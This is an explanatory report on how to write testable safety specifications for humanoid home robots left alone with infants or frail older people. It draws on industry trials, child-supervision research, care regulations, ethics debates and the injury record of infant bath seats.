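# Specifying acceptable behaviour for general-purpose robots left with infants or frail older people

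## What home robots can do and what unsupervised care demands

A general-purpose robot is one that can move about, handle objects and attempt many tasks on request, including tasks its maker did not program individually. Several companies now take orders for humanoid versions meant for housework, and some industry leaders expect such machines to look after people as well. At Davos in January 2026, Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a humanoid named Optimus, asked who wouldn't want a robot to "watch over your kids", "assuming it's very safe". According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Musk also said that there are too few young people to care for the old, and that a robot that could protect an elderly parent would be amazing to have. Axios' *Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk expected Tesla to sell humanoids to the public by the end of 2027.

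"Very safe" is too vague to test, so testers need a specification, a written statement of what the robot must do, may do and must never do, and under which conditions. Makers with no interest in childcare need one too. 1X, which sells its humanoid NEO as a housekeeper, has advertised that NEO can turn any prompt into new actions, "even without prior examples". A parent who owns such a robot will sooner or later ask it to watch the baby during a trip to the pharmacy. Engineers call this foreseeable misuse, meaning use the maker did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour.

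### Three layers and a remote operator

If someone asks the robot to fetch a cardigan from the bedroom, the request passes through three layers of software in a typical current design.

The top layer is a reasoning model, similar to those behind chatbots, that takes in camera images as well as text. It breaks the request into steps: go to the bedroom, find the cardigan, pick it up, come back. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's version, which observes the room, passes instructions to the layer below, tracks progress and corrects itself if a step fails. It can plan tasks that last several minutes. Google DeepMind also tests whether it asks for human help when uncertain.

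The next layer is a vision-language-action model, an AI model that turns camera images and words into robot movements. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), a summary of the model's uses and limits, lists the inputs as text, images and data on the robot's own body position. The output is numbers that drive the motors. This layer has to be fast. In *Helix*, from the Californian humanoid maker Figure, it issues commands 200 times a second while a slower model above it handles the goals. Many humanoids pair a planner with an action model in this way, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026).

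The lowest layer is a conventional controller that keeps the robot balanced, steers it around obstacles and limits its force, backed by safety functions in the hardware. Google DeepMind recommends this layered arrangement to anyone building on its action model. Engineers like to put their guarantees in the lowest layer because they can work out in advance what a conventional controller will do. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, however, describes a lowest layer that is itself a learned system, trained in simulation across more than 200,000 parallel environments. A robot built like that needs its hard limits somewhere else, and anyone judging its specification should ask where.

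The layers also take different kinds of rule. A developer can tell the reasoning model in plain English never to feed the baby, and it will probably comply. A speed limit in a conventional controller will hold unless something breaks. The action model between them is harder to constrain because it learned its movements from examples, and the only way to find out how it moves near a baby is to test it many times.

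A remote operator, who sees through the robot's cameras and can control it from elsewhere, stands in for the upper two layers. According to The Robot Report, NEO's owner can schedule a 1X employee to guide it through a chore it doesn't yet know, and the robot learns from the session. 1X also promises "no-go" zones in the home and the ability to blur people's faces. These features make sense for housekeeping but can work against care. An operator who comes by appointment will probably be absent when someone falls. If the bathroom is a no-go zone, the robot can't find a person on the bathroom floor, and blurring faces may hide that a baby has turned blue.

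### Home robots in late 2026

Few humanoid robots do useful work anywhere, let alone in homes. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025 and only a few thousand of them do useful work. Buyers wanted most of the others for entertainment.

1X's NEO, which costs $20,000 or $499 a month, is the best-known robot offered to private households. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* reports that the first year's production sold out within five days of pre-orders opening in October 2025, and that 1X made the robot light and soft, without pinch points. Notebookcheck gives its weight as just under 30 kg but its maximum lift as about 70 kg, enough in principle to pick up a baby and many frail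 adults. 1X planned the first deliveries to private customers for the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*, and in early October it was still taking pre-orders.

It is less clear how much NEO will do by itself. When pre-orders opened over a year ago, a Wall Street Journal reporter tried the robot and saw no autonomous actions, according to Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for Neo Home Robot*. 1X now promises "basic autonomy" on delivery, with remote experts for harder tasks, according to Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Other companies also rely on people. De La Cruz (2026), in *Present-Day Developments*, describes a San Francisco woman who tried a $30-an-hour humanoid cleaner from Tau Robotics, which a human operator controlled remotely, and thought it did a solid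 job.

China may be further along, judging by its companies' own figures. One maker, Weilai Buyuan, told the state news agency Xinhua that more than 500 households pay to use its robots for basic chores, companionship and minding pets.

### Figure's trial in thirty homes

The most informative public numbers on autonomy come from Figure, which does not yet sell to households. Metatrends' *Figure’s General Purpose Robot* describes a plan for a small test in homes during 2026. An unfamiliar home is a hard test because every home has different objects in different places (Physical Intelligence, *π0.5*, 2025). In September 2026 Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its robots to work there without new training.

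*Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, an article by the technology desk of the Chinese company Tencent (腾讯科技), reports that Figure gave no partial credit, used one fixed version of the model for each task, and counted a trial as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. The counts below come from *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), published by the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园).

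| Task | What counted as success | Successes in 140 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | Pillows in place, cover drawn up and flat | 94 (67%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 87 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 (40%) |

Overall, the robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. A comparison model without pretraining on Figure's large dataset of human behaviour succeeded in about 9%. Figure calls the result "zero-shot", but the robot had trained on all three chores elsewhere, and only the homes and objects were new to it.

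Whether 56% is bad depends on how long the task is. If each towel were an independent attempt, a robot that got 89% of towels right would finish all four about 62% of the time. For the toys, a success rate of about 94% per toy would produce the 40%. Small error rates accumulate over long jobs, and care is a very long one. Sunday Robotics, a rival, reports 778 successes in 785 attempts at folding garments, or 99.1%. 极客公园 rightly warns against comparing this with Figure's towels, since one Sunday attempt is one garment. But even at 99.1%, a robot has only about a 40% chance of folding a hundred garments without a failure.

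Tony Zhao, co-founder of Figure's competitor Sunday, responded to Figure's result by saying that useful work takes both generalisation and reliability, and pointed to the trials that failed. Although he has a competing interest, his point seems right for care, because a robot that succeeds in an unfamiliar house one day and fails there the next can't be left in charge of anyone.

The 56% figure also weights all failures equally. Finishing late, leaving one toy under the sofa and needing a human to step in for safety each count as one failure, though they are very different events for a crawling baby. The rule on safety interventions also implies that somebody was watching the robot.

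Whether more data will close the gap is disputed. Figure trained models on four sizes of dataset and found that each doubling of the data cut the error in predicting the robot's next movement by an amount it could forecast. That is encouraging, but a robot with a lower prediction error may not finish more chores. According to a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed in January that humanoids would match human-level ability within the year, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun said at Davos that none of the companies building them knows how to make them smart enough to be useful. Figure says it has not solved the general problem. 苏 (2026), in *居家机器人，何时进家门？*, reports that Liu Shaoshan, who directs a robotics centre in Shenzhen, says Figure's result still awaits independent verification. These numbers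 will probably be out of date within a year, so a specification should state the performance that care requires, which robots would then have to meet.

### What changes when nobody else is there

Robot developers are more modest than Musk about care. In *机器人，离服务“一老一小”还有多远*, 潘 and 赵 (2026) interviewed developers for Xinhua at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August. The developers said that today's robots cannot look after older people who can no longer care for themselves. The robots mostly offer reminders and remote monitoring, such as letting a relative check on someone or seeking help after a fall. The products on show for children were for learning and play, such as English practice, chess and hide-and-seek, and are not much use to a baby.

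Care differs from chores because, during chores, a healthy adult at home makes up for the robot's mistakes. The adult steps aside, says "stop", picks up a dropped knife and complains to the company. Care is unsupervised when no capable adult can see, hear and reach the person in time to prevent harm. A parent watching a camera feed on a phone can see and hear the child but can't reach them. A remote operator can reach the person only through the robot's arms, and so can't physically help if a fault disables the robot.

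Two households show what this means in practice.

In the infant case, a ten-month-old who crawls and pulls up to stand is alone with the robot for 90 minutes, first asleep and then awake. The parent is 15 minutes away.

In the elder case, an 84-year-old is alone with the robot on weekdays from 9 to 5. The person has mild dementia and osteoporosis (bones that break easily) and uses a walking frame. A daughter is 25 minutes away.

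A caregiver is the parent, relative or paid worker who remains responsible for the infant or older person while the robot is present. The parent and the daughter are the caregivers here.

Neither the baby nor the 84-year-old can reliably get out of the robot's way. The baby may well crawl towards it, and someone with a walking frame can't sidestep it. A bump that would bruise the daughter could break her parent's hip. Neither can be relied on to correct the robot, since the baby can't speak and the 84-year-old may sincerely but wrongly insist on not having had lunch. Calling for help requires a phone within reach and the presence of mind to use it. The baby can't consent to being left with the robot, while the older person may agree one day and be frightened of it the next. Afterwards, neither may be able to tell anyone what happened, which leaves the robot's own records as the main evidence.

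A robot can also cause harm by omission, which is injury that follows because it failed to act, for example by not responding to choking. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* shows a model analysing a video of a child near an electrical outlet. The model identifies the risk as electric shock and gives 3.5 seconds as the last possible time to intervene. With the parent 15 minutes away, the robot would have to reach the child itself, and Parada concedes that Google DeepMind's robots have some way to go on movement speed.

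When something goes wrong with an industrial robot, stopping is usually the right response. Salvador notes that BMW put up extra safety barriers and partitions when Figure's earlier robot worked at its plant in South Carolina. A robot that freezes behind a barrier has reached a safe state, a condition it can enter after a fault in which no one is at unacceptable risk. But a robot that freezes while holding a baby leaves the baby at unacceptable risk, so it needs a handover, which means passing the situation to a person, remote or on site, who can deal with it.

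Long hours of use make even rare faults more likely to appear. The BMW pilot ran for about 1,250 operating hours, a total the elder case would pass in under eight months at 40 hours a week. At that rate, a fault that occurs once in a thousand hours would occur about twice a year, with nobody else in the house. By then the daughter may have stopped ringing at lunchtime because nothing has gone wrong so far. This is over-reliance, which means trusting a device more than its performance warrants and therefore checking on it less.

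### Who writes the specification, and who checks it

A specification for either household starts with the permitted conditions: the people, tasks, places, durations and distances from help for which the robot is approved. Its requirements should be specific enough to test, which "The robot monitors the user's wellbeing" is not. A tester with a stopwatch can check "If the user is on the floor, the robot calls the daughter within 30 seconds and keeps the line open", even if 30 seconds turns out to be the wrong figure.

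The robot's maker is the natural author of the specification, because it chooses the hardware, the models and the limits. It can't leave the job to the AI supplier. Google DeepMind tells prospective testers that safe use is their responsibility, and says its feature for stopping near people is not a guaranteed safety-rated system. The maker will also need people with experience of care, since a robotics engineer may never have watched someone with dementia try to stand up.

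Someone with no stake in the robot's sale should check its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Enforcement is more divided. The robot's software can block forbidden tasks, and the caregiver can keep to the permitted hours and distances. Regulators and courts can act against the maker, but often only after something has gone wrong.

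Software updates can make earlier tests and approvals out of date. Figure froze its model for each task before testing it, so its 56% result applies only to those versions. 1X promises that NEO will gain abilities with every update, which is a selling point for a housekeeper. But an update may also change how a robot behaves after someone has approved it for elder care, so the specification has to name the software version it covers and say which changes require a new check.

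## Choosing the care a robot may be left to do

"Looking after Mum" is too broad for anyone to approve or refuse, because it includes drinks, pills, trips to the bathroom, conversation and the risk of a fall. A robot may handle some of these well and others dangerously. A specification therefore has to set the permitted conditions task by task, stating who the person is, what the task is, how long it lasts, how far away the nearest capable adult is, and whether a failure can be undone.

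### Drawing the five lines

It's better to describe the person by ability than by age or diagnosis. "Infant" covers both a newborn who stays where a parent puts them and a ten-month-old who can crawl to the robot and pull up on its leg. Whoever writes the specification should ask whether this person can get out of the way, recognise danger, call for help and refuse. The answers change, so each approval needs a review date. A baby who pulls up to stand today may be climbing in a few months, and an infection can leave an older person badly confused overnight.

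Each permitted task has to be defined narrowly, because "help in the bathroom" could mean switching on a light or taking the full weight of someone who has slipped. An owner can ask a general-purpose robot for almost anything, and a list of prohibitions would always miss some harmful requests. The care specification should therefore list what the robot may do and have it refuse everything else.

The specification needs a time limit per session and another per week. Battery life is one reason for the session limit. According to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026), the Chinese maker UBTech defended a battery life of two to four hours as the norm for mass-produced full-size humanoids. That covers the infant's 90 minutes, but the eight-hour day in the elder case would take two to four charges, so the specification must state who will watch the person while the robot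 recharges. The weekly limit matters because the main worries about babies' emotional development are about long and regular exposure.

The infant case has another problem with duration. The baby is asleep at the start of the 90 minutes and awake by the end, and nobody can schedule when it wakes. If the robot may watch only a sleeping baby, its permission lapses when the baby wakes, with the parent still 15 minutes away.

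Distance is the time from the alarm until an adult reaches the person. It includes noticing the phone, finding the car keys and parking, so the 15 and 25 minutes in the two cases are optimistic. The specification should name an adult who has agreed to stay available. A remote operator doesn't count, because they can help only with the robot's arms.

When judging whether a failure can be undone, the specification's writer should consider the worst credible failure, not the usual one. Spilt water can be mopped up, but no one can reliably reverse a double dose of a strong medicine, and many people never fully recover from a broken hip.

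These last two lines mean that a robot may do a task alone only if whatever could plausibly go wrong can wait for the adult to arrive. A late lunch can wait 25 minutes, but a blocked airway can kill within a few minutes, before either caregiver could get there. Sharkey and Sharkey, in *The crying shame of robot nannies* (2010), imagined moving a parent's workplace further and further from home, and compared finding the limit to deciding how many lost hairs make someone bald. They're probably right that there is no clear limit for childcare as a whole. It is easier to set one for a single task, because it depends on how soon an adult would have to respond to that task's worst failure.

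### What supervision consists of

In child-injury research, Saluja and colleagues set out the elements of supervision in 2004, and the psychologist Barbara Morrongiello developed them into a definition. Morrongiello and Schell (2009), in *Child Injury*, explain that supervision consists of attention (how much the adult watches and listens), proximity (whether the child is within arm's reach) and continuity (whether attention and proximity are constant, intermittent or absent). They expect the risk of injury to be lowest when the adult is constantly touching, watching and listening to the child.

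Most of the evidence links closer supervision of children to fewer injuries. In a study of two- and three-year-olds at home, researchers distinguished five levels of supervision and found that injuries became more frequent as the level fell. Another study compared injured children at an emergency department with ill children of the same age and sex. The injured children had been less closely supervised when they were hurt than the ill children were when they last did the same activity. Injuries also seem to be more severe when supervision is less close. *What is the Relationship between Risky Outdoor Play and Health in Children?* cites a study of injured children under five in which those admitted to hospital had lower supervision scores than those sent home. These studies rely heavily on parents' reports, and parents have reasons to remember themselves as attentive. The studies also can't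 fully separate the effects of careless supervision from those of a child's adventurousness. Still, close supervision very probably prevents some injuries.

A robot assigned only to watch someone could do so more continuously than a person, because it would have no other tasks. Morrongiello and Schell cite a finding that young children at home with a parent spend about 8% of their waking time under looser supervision, such as out of the parent's view. The Australian Institute of Family Studies' *The role of supervisory neglect in childhood injury* points out that competing demands make it impossible to supervise a child all the time.

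Attention is harder to judge. A robot can watch and listen through cameras and microphones, but it might track a baby's position perfectly without recognising that a silent baby with an open mouth is choking. Researchers also distinguish supervision from monitoring, which is a general awareness of what a child is doing, like that of a parent checking the robot's video feed from the pharmacy.

Proximity is the part of supervision that a robot provides least well. Being within arm's reach matters because an adult can then, for example, catch a toddler or clear a baby's mouth. *Stages of development and injury patterns in the early years* describes the best supervision as keeping the caregiver "within both sight and reach" of the child. A robot that can't safely pick up a baby is not within reach in this sense, however close it stands.

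Standing close may even increase the risk of injury. Morrongiello and Schell describe a review of 334 farm injuries that killed children or put them in hospital. About a third happened under what would normally count as adequate supervision, because a child near a working adult was also near machinery and animals. A humanoid robot poses a similar problem, because moving closer to supervise a crawling baby also brings its weight and motors closer.

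Talking won't make up for this. In the one study of siblings that Morrongiello and Schell found, parents reported that children of about six supervised two-year-olds much as parents did. But the two-year-olds obeyed their older siblings less than their parents, and disobedience predicted injuries. A robot could likewise give the right instructions and be ignored, and a ten-month-old would understand few of the words.

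None of this applies directly to the 84-year-old, who would find a companion always within arm's reach unbearable. An adult who has managed a kitchen for sixty years needs someone to notice a fall and otherwise keep out of the way.

### What the rules require of people

Rules for paid carers offer a yardstick. The table sets England's statutory framework for nurseries beside California's licensing rules for infant centres.

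| | England | California |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing | One adult for every three children under two | One teacher for every four infants |
| Watching | Usually within sight and hearing of staff, always within one or the other | Constant, by direct sight |
| Sleep | Frequent checks | A physical check every 15 minutes |
| First aid | Someone with a current paediatric certificate always on the premises | Someone with current paediatric first-aid and resuscitation training always on site |
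| Background | Enhanced criminal-records check | Fingerprint check of state and federal records, plus a child-abuse register |

Rules for the care of older people contain fewer numbers. English regulations require care providers to have "sufficient" suitably qualified staff but set no staffing ratio. US federal rules require home health aides working for Medicare-certified agencies to have at least 75 hours of training, including 16 hours of supervised practice, unless they pass an equivalent state programme or competency evaluation.

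A robot could pass most of this list and still be unable to help a choking child. With only one baby to look after, it easily beats both staffing ratios, and its camera stays on the baby all the time. But the rules leave out everything that can be taken for granted in an adult. For example, no inspector checks whether a nursery worker can tell a baby from a doll, or will put down a phone when a child screams.

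Other rows list checks that test the wrong thing in a robot. A first-aid certificate shows that a person has practised on a mannequin, and we trust people to adapt to a real baby wedged behind a sofa. Figure's 56% success rate at chores in unfamiliar homes is a reason not to extend that trust to robots. A criminal-records check is meant to find signs of bad intentions in someone's past. The nearest equivalent for a robot is to check its software version, the incident record of every unit running that version, and its security against intruders. The remote operators are people, so they should pass the same checks as a nursery worker.

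Whoever writes the specification has to work out the purpose of each rule and write a requirement that serves it. For example, "a certificate in paediatric first aid" becomes "clears a simulated airway blockage in an infant mannequin, in any position and in any room of the test home, within a stated time". If no robot can pass this test, a robot can't replace the adult who holds the certificate.

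A robot should meet these standards even though, as a maker might object, parents hire teenagers who meet none of them. Sharkey and Sharkey note that UK law sets no minimum age for babysitters. But a parent knows roughly what a sensible fifteen-year-old can do, and a bad babysitter endangers only one family, while a bad software update can reach every household that owns the robot on the same night.

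### Babies, attachment and neglect

Sharkey and Sharkey would object to leaving babies with a robot for long periods even if it could meet all the physical requirements. Their reasons come from research on attachment, the deep emotional bond between an infant and a caregiver.

They argue that babies form a secure attachment when a carer reads their signals and responds promptly and appropriately. In their view, a robot may respond promptly but can't respond appropriately, because that requires understanding why the baby is crying. They claim that children will still bond with robots, so a child who spends most of the time with one will be insecurely attached at best, and may develop the disorders seen in neglected children.

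The claim about sensitive carers has the best support. For example, among children aged 12 to 19 months, attachment security with a childminder varied with the quality of the childminder's interactions with them.

The claim about what robots can understand is now the most outdated. In 2010 a leading childcare robot, NEC's PaPeRo, avoided difficult conversations by joking or dancing. Today's models interpret scenes and speech far better, but a model that can describe a crying baby may still fail to identify what that particular baby needs. A maker who claims its robot can do this should have to prove it with babies whose parents are in the room.

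As evidence that children will bond with robots, Sharkey and Sharkey cite a five-month study of QRIO, a small humanoid robot, in a day-care centre. Children aged 10 to 24 months touched it more than they touched a teddy bear or an inert robot, and the researchers reported bonding. Sharkey and Sharkey acknowledge that hugging falls short of attachment as psychologists define it. Petters and colleagues replied that children are unlikely to become attached to a robot if any people are around.

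The evidence of lasting damage comes from extreme cases. Baby monkeys raised with cloth-covered dummies clung to them for comfort but still grew up with abnormal behaviour. Children left in Romanian orphanages did much worse intellectually than children raised in their own families. No one can ethically run an equivalent experiment with children and robots. In their reply to commentators, *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door* (2010), Sharkey and Sharkey say they chose the extreme case deliberately, just as engineers test a system until it breaks and then work backwards.

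Almost all the commentators agreed that exclusive care by robots would be bad, but Sharkey and Sharkey think a couple of hours a day is probably no worse than television, as long as people are careful about what the robot is allowed to do. Two commentators, Zoll and Spielhagen, disagreed. They argued that even part-time care by an interactive robot might affect attachment, and that makers should show that the robot benefits the child as well as doing no harm. That seems a fair demand, although we don't usually ask makers of other childcare products, such as playpens, to meet it.

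In her reply, *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage*, Joanna Bryson puts responsibility on the parents and sees the roboticist's main duties as educating them and studying the effects on children. This works if parents understand what they have bought. Sharkey and Sharkey answer that a robot that looks attentive and affectionate may mislead the parents as much as the child.

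So it is hard to condemn an occasional 90 minutes with a robot on grounds of attachment alone. The bigger worry is that parents will come to use the robot more often. Another commentator, Whitby, described how parents might begin with good intentions and a time limit, then relax the limit under pressure from long working hours. Ninety minutes every weekday adds up to seven and a half hours a week. A weekly cap in the robot's software would answer much of this objection, provided the parent can't switch it off.

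A more immediate problem is that a robot with a fixed friendly face might encourage a baby to keep crawling at the top of the stairs. Babies of around this age look at a caregiver's face when they're unsure whether something is safe. In experiments with a glass-covered drop, they crawled across if their mother smiled and backed away if she looked afraid. It is speculative that they would respond to a robot's face in the same way, but a tester could check this with a covered drop and a parent present.

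### Older people, company and consent

The best-known case against robots in elder care comes from *In the hands of machines?* (2006), by the philosopher Robert Sparrow and the aged-care consultant Linda Sparrow. They make two separate arguments, one about human contact and one about respect.

The argument about contact is that robots doing practical work would leave older people lonelier. For some frail people, the only regular visitors are those who wash them, dress them or clean the house. Employers are short of money, and staff accounted for 75–80% of operating costs in Australian high-care homes, so robots that could do this work would replace the visitors, whatever the robots' designers intended. Sparrow and Sparrow do not object to machines that help a carer lift someone or carry trays, as long as nobody cuts the carer's hours in return.

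This prediction about budgets is plausible, but it applies less clearly to someone who already spends the day alone. In the elder case, a robot that fetches a drink at eleven o'clock replaces nobody, unless the daughter then cancels the cleaner. To guard against that, the specification might permit the robot only while the person gets at least as many weekly visits as before, and have the daughter confirm this each month. Liu Shaoshan, the Shenzhen robotics researcher, argues similarly in *居家机器人，何时进家门？* that in elder care and children's companionship, robots should strengthen people's ability to care and not replace their emotional ties.

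The argument about respect would hold even if the budgets were generous. Sparrow and Sparrow say that a robot doesn't care about anyone, so a person who feels cared for by one is mistaken about what it is. Most people want to be loved, not merely to believe they are, which is why few would choose to live inside a machine that simulated a happier life. Comforting someone through such a mistake deceives them and therefore treats them without respect.

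But people can enjoy a robot without being fooled by it. Sparrow and Sparrow accept this but compare the pleasure to having an interesting view from the window, which is a poor substitute for company. Perhaps it is, but few people would give up the view for that reason. And much of the help the 84-year-old needs, such as being brought a glass of water, involves no pretence.

Coeckelbergh (2009) examined four such objections, that machines offer no felt care, no good care, no private care and no real care. He argued that none of them justifies rejecting the technology outright, but that they oblige its supporters to say what good care is. One answer comes from the capabilities approach, developed by Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, which judges an arrangement by what it leaves people able to do and to be. In *The Intervention of Robot Caregivers and the Cultivation of Children's Capability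 to Play*, Pearson and Borenstein (2011) used this approach to extend their earlier, favourable work on robot care to children with impairments. They argue that robots could take over some of the daily work that exhausts carers and leave more time for play, and they assume that human carers would still be present for a significant part of the time. By the same measure, an 84-year-old benefits from being able to get a drink without waiting until five o'clock.

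Sparrow and Sparrow also argue that part of being in control of your life is having another person take your wishes seriously, which a robot that carries out orders can't do. This is a strong reason to keep visits from people, but it gives little reason to stop a robot from bringing someone a drink when they ask for one.

Sparrow and Sparrow proposed using robots only in caring roles that fully informed older people consent to. These people should hear from roboticists and critics before deciding, and should have real options, including shorter hours of human care. Sparrow and Sparrow doubted that such a group would accept robots in most caring roles. They mentioned a trial in which older participants were enthusiastic about a robot, but suspected that the researchers' attention was part of the reason.

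An adult who can choose may accept a risk that nobody may accept for a baby. Many people with brittle bones would rather live at home with some danger of falling than in a care home with less. A parent decides for a baby, but must do so in the baby's interests and not for the parent's own convenience. This difference also affects the use of force. Sharkey and Sharkey worry that a robot which takes matches from a child could be a step towards "authoritarian robotics". Physically stopping a baby is an ordinary part of childcare, but it is usually wrong to do the same to an adult who wants to go into the garden.

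Mild dementia falls between these. A person may be able to decide about a drink but not to weigh up a medication plan, and may manage better in the morning than in the afternoon. The daughter should therefore ask her parent at a good time of day, with the robot in the room and alternatives such as a day centre on offer, and ask again every few weeks. If her parent tells the robot to go away, it should go, regardless of any earlier agreement. It should also say that it is a machine whenever someone seems unsure.

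### When the alternative is nobody

The most persuasive argument for robot care is that many people have no carer for a robot to replace. Almost a third of American parents who look for childcare have trouble finding it, according to Technology and Society's *Taking Care With Caregiving Robots*. In *A qualitative study on the vulnerability factors of unintentional injuries among children*, a widow in the Chinese province of Guizhou says she had to take part-time work and sometimes left her two children unsupervised. *Nonadult Supervision of Children in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, which draws on 61 national surveys, describes time without an adult as routine for children around the world. Pearson and Borenstein add that a drunk or distraught adult may be more dangerous than no adult at all. A robot would seem better than either.

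A robot carer may well be better than nothing for a family that has no other choice. Sharkey and Sharkey concede this for conditions like those in the Romanian orphanages, but they fear that people will use the same argument in places that really need more staff. Sparrow and Sparrow say that asking people to choose between a robot and no carer misrepresents their options.

A robot can also increase the total danger to a baby by leading the parent to go out more often, even if it makes each hour without an adult safer. If it halves the danger of each such hour but the parent goes out three times as often, the total danger rises by half. Without the robot, the parent in the infant case would probably never leave a ten-month-old alone for 90 minutes. The realistic alternatives are taking the baby along, asking a neighbour or going later, all of which are safer than using the robot.

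For the 84-year-old, it is often accurate to compare the robot with having nobody there. Many people in this position already spend weekdays alone, and their relatives can't give up work. The robot then has to make the day safer than it would be if the person were alone with an alarm pendant, a cheap device that many frail people already wear.

### Sorting the tasks

The table applies the five lines to both households and assumes robots with roughly today's abilities. "Adult nearby" means an adult in the same home, awake and able to reach the person within seconds.

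| Task | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching a cold drink for the 84-year-old | Alone | A spill can wait, if the robot keeps people off the wet floor. Anyone with swallowing problems needs a separate assessment. |
| Reminding the 84-year-old about pills | Alone | The daughter can usually put a missed reminder right by phone. Medicines with critical timing need another safeguard. |
| Handing out the pills | Excluded | The person may sincerely deny having taken them, and nobody can reliably undo a double dose. |
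| Chatting with the 84-year-old | Alone | Little can go wrong quickly, if the person wants it and human visits continue. |
| Calling for help after a fall | Alone | It adds help where there was none. The robot must not try to lift the person. |
| Lifting the 84-year-old from bed to chair | Adult nearby | A drop could break a hip, so a trained carer must keep hands on the person throughout. |
| Bathing either person | Excluded | Drowning, scalds and slips happen too fast for rescue from another room. |
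| Watching the sleeping infant | Adult nearby | The robot can raise the alarm but can't be trusted to clear an airway. |
| Watching the infant awake | Adult nearby | The robot should stay still and out of the baby's reach, as an extra pair of eyes for short periods. |
| Feeding the infant | Excluded | Choking can be silent, and the adult who would have to respond should do the feeding. |
| Carrying the infant | Excluded | An adult across the room can't catch a falling baby. |

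Some of these verdicts are debatable. A maker with good evidence might reclassify lifting or carrying, and a cautious daughter might forbid the robot to bring drinks to someone who tends to jump up when it enters. The infant case is clearer, because none of the infant tasks is suitable for the robot to do alone. The parent is 15 minutes away, so the robot would be outside its permitted conditions for the whole 90 minutes.

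If a robot is not fit to be left alone with a baby, the maker should say so before the sale, and the robot should refuse when a parent asks it to babysit. Some parents will still leave for a short errand, such as a trip to the pharmacy, so the specification also needs rules for a robot left alone with a baby, starting with calling the parent back.

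## Listing hazards from the record of infant products

For decades, makers of baby equipment have sold products meant for use with an adult in the room, and they know that some parents leave for a moment. Home robots are too new to have their own injury record, so the best guide to what will go wrong in the two households is what has gone wrong with simpler products.

### What a baby does with a product

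The usual method for finding hazards comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 50. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote it for people who draft product standards. They reviewed it in 2023 and kept it in force.

A hazard, in their definition, is a potential source of harm, and a risk combines how probable the harm is with how severe it would be. To find hazards, the designer asks what a child at a given stage of development can reach, climb, swallow or get stuck in, then follows each answer through a chain of events to an injury. For example, a curious child climbs a ladder, can't tell that it is unstable, and falls because their grip is weak.

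At ten months a baby puts almost everything in its mouth, pokes fingers into openings, bangs things together and passes them from hand to hand. It will probably chew a humanoid robot's charging cable, push a finger into an elbow joint and pull itself up on a leg. Babies also have large, heavy heads, so they can topple head first into things they lean over. ISO/IEC note that children have drowned in buckets with only a little water in them, so a robot that mops the kitchen and leaves the bucket out creates a drowning hazard.

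The hazard list for a ten-month-old should also include what the baby will be able to do next month.

ISO/IEC object to calling any of this "misuse". They regard it as normal childhood behaviour and warn that the label leads to bad decisions about hazards. The word is still useful for adults, as long as the maker designs for foreseeable misuse and doesn't treat it as an excuse.

One way to find hazards is to imagine how a tired person with one hand free would use the robot. A parent will ask it to hold the baby for a second, or stand the robot at the top of the stairs instead of a gate. A 90-minute absence will become two hours if there is a queue at the pharmacy. An 84-year-old will lean on the robot, hang a coat over its cameras and unplug its charger to boil the kettle. A daughter who is late for work will tell it to hand over the tablets just this once.

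Guide 50 covers only children, but its questions also work for an 84-year-old. The main difference is that an adult has a right to sharp knives, hot tea and the stairs. A designer can't childproof the home of someone who has lived there for decades, and should concentrate on the hazards the robot would add.

Once the hazards are listed, ISO/IEC rank the possible safeguards. They prefer ones built into the product, because these work without anyone having to know or do anything. Safeguards in the installation, such as bolting something to the floor, come next, followed by protective equipment and careful behaviour. Warnings come last, and ISO/IEC cite research showing that labels have limited effect compared with removing the hazard.

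### Bath seats and "never leave a child alone"

A bath seat holds a sitting baby upright in the tub, which frees the parent's hands for washing. Makers market it for babies from about five months, when they can sit unaided, to about ten months, when they start pulling themselves up.

*The role of bathtub seats and rings in infant drowning deaths* (Rauchschwalbe, Brenner and Smith, 1997) examined 32 drownings in the United States between 1983 and 1995. According to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), where Rauchschwalbe worked, the caregivers had left the babies alone for six minutes on average. About a quarter of those who left went to use the phone and another quarter to see to other children. Most of the rest went to get a towel or clothes, or to do a chore. The parent in the infant case would need more than twice those six minutes to get home.

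CPSC repeatedly warned parents never to leave a child alone in the tub. In 1997, when it knew of 45 deaths, it said this applied with or without a bath seat. A later alert, issued when it knew of 66 deaths, told parents not to leave even to answer the doorbell or telephone. By November 2009 the count had reached 174, according to CPSC's *Safety Standard for Infant Bath Seats* (2010).

A parent can agree with such a warning and still think that fetching a towel will take only ten seconds. The seat may encourage leaving the baby, because a baby sitting upright in a plastic ring looks secure. Rauchschwalbe and colleagues suspected that the seats increased the danger by making caregivers more likely to leave. The Consumer Federation of America (2010) reported that parents with a bath seat assume they can use more water or step out briefly.

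A list of deaths can't prove this suspicion, because it leaves out all the babies who bathed safely. Many children also drown in baths without a seat. Of 292 bathtub drownings that CPSC recorded between 1996 and 1999, at least 29 involved a bath seat. But the deaths do show that some caregivers left the room despite a clear warning repeated for years.

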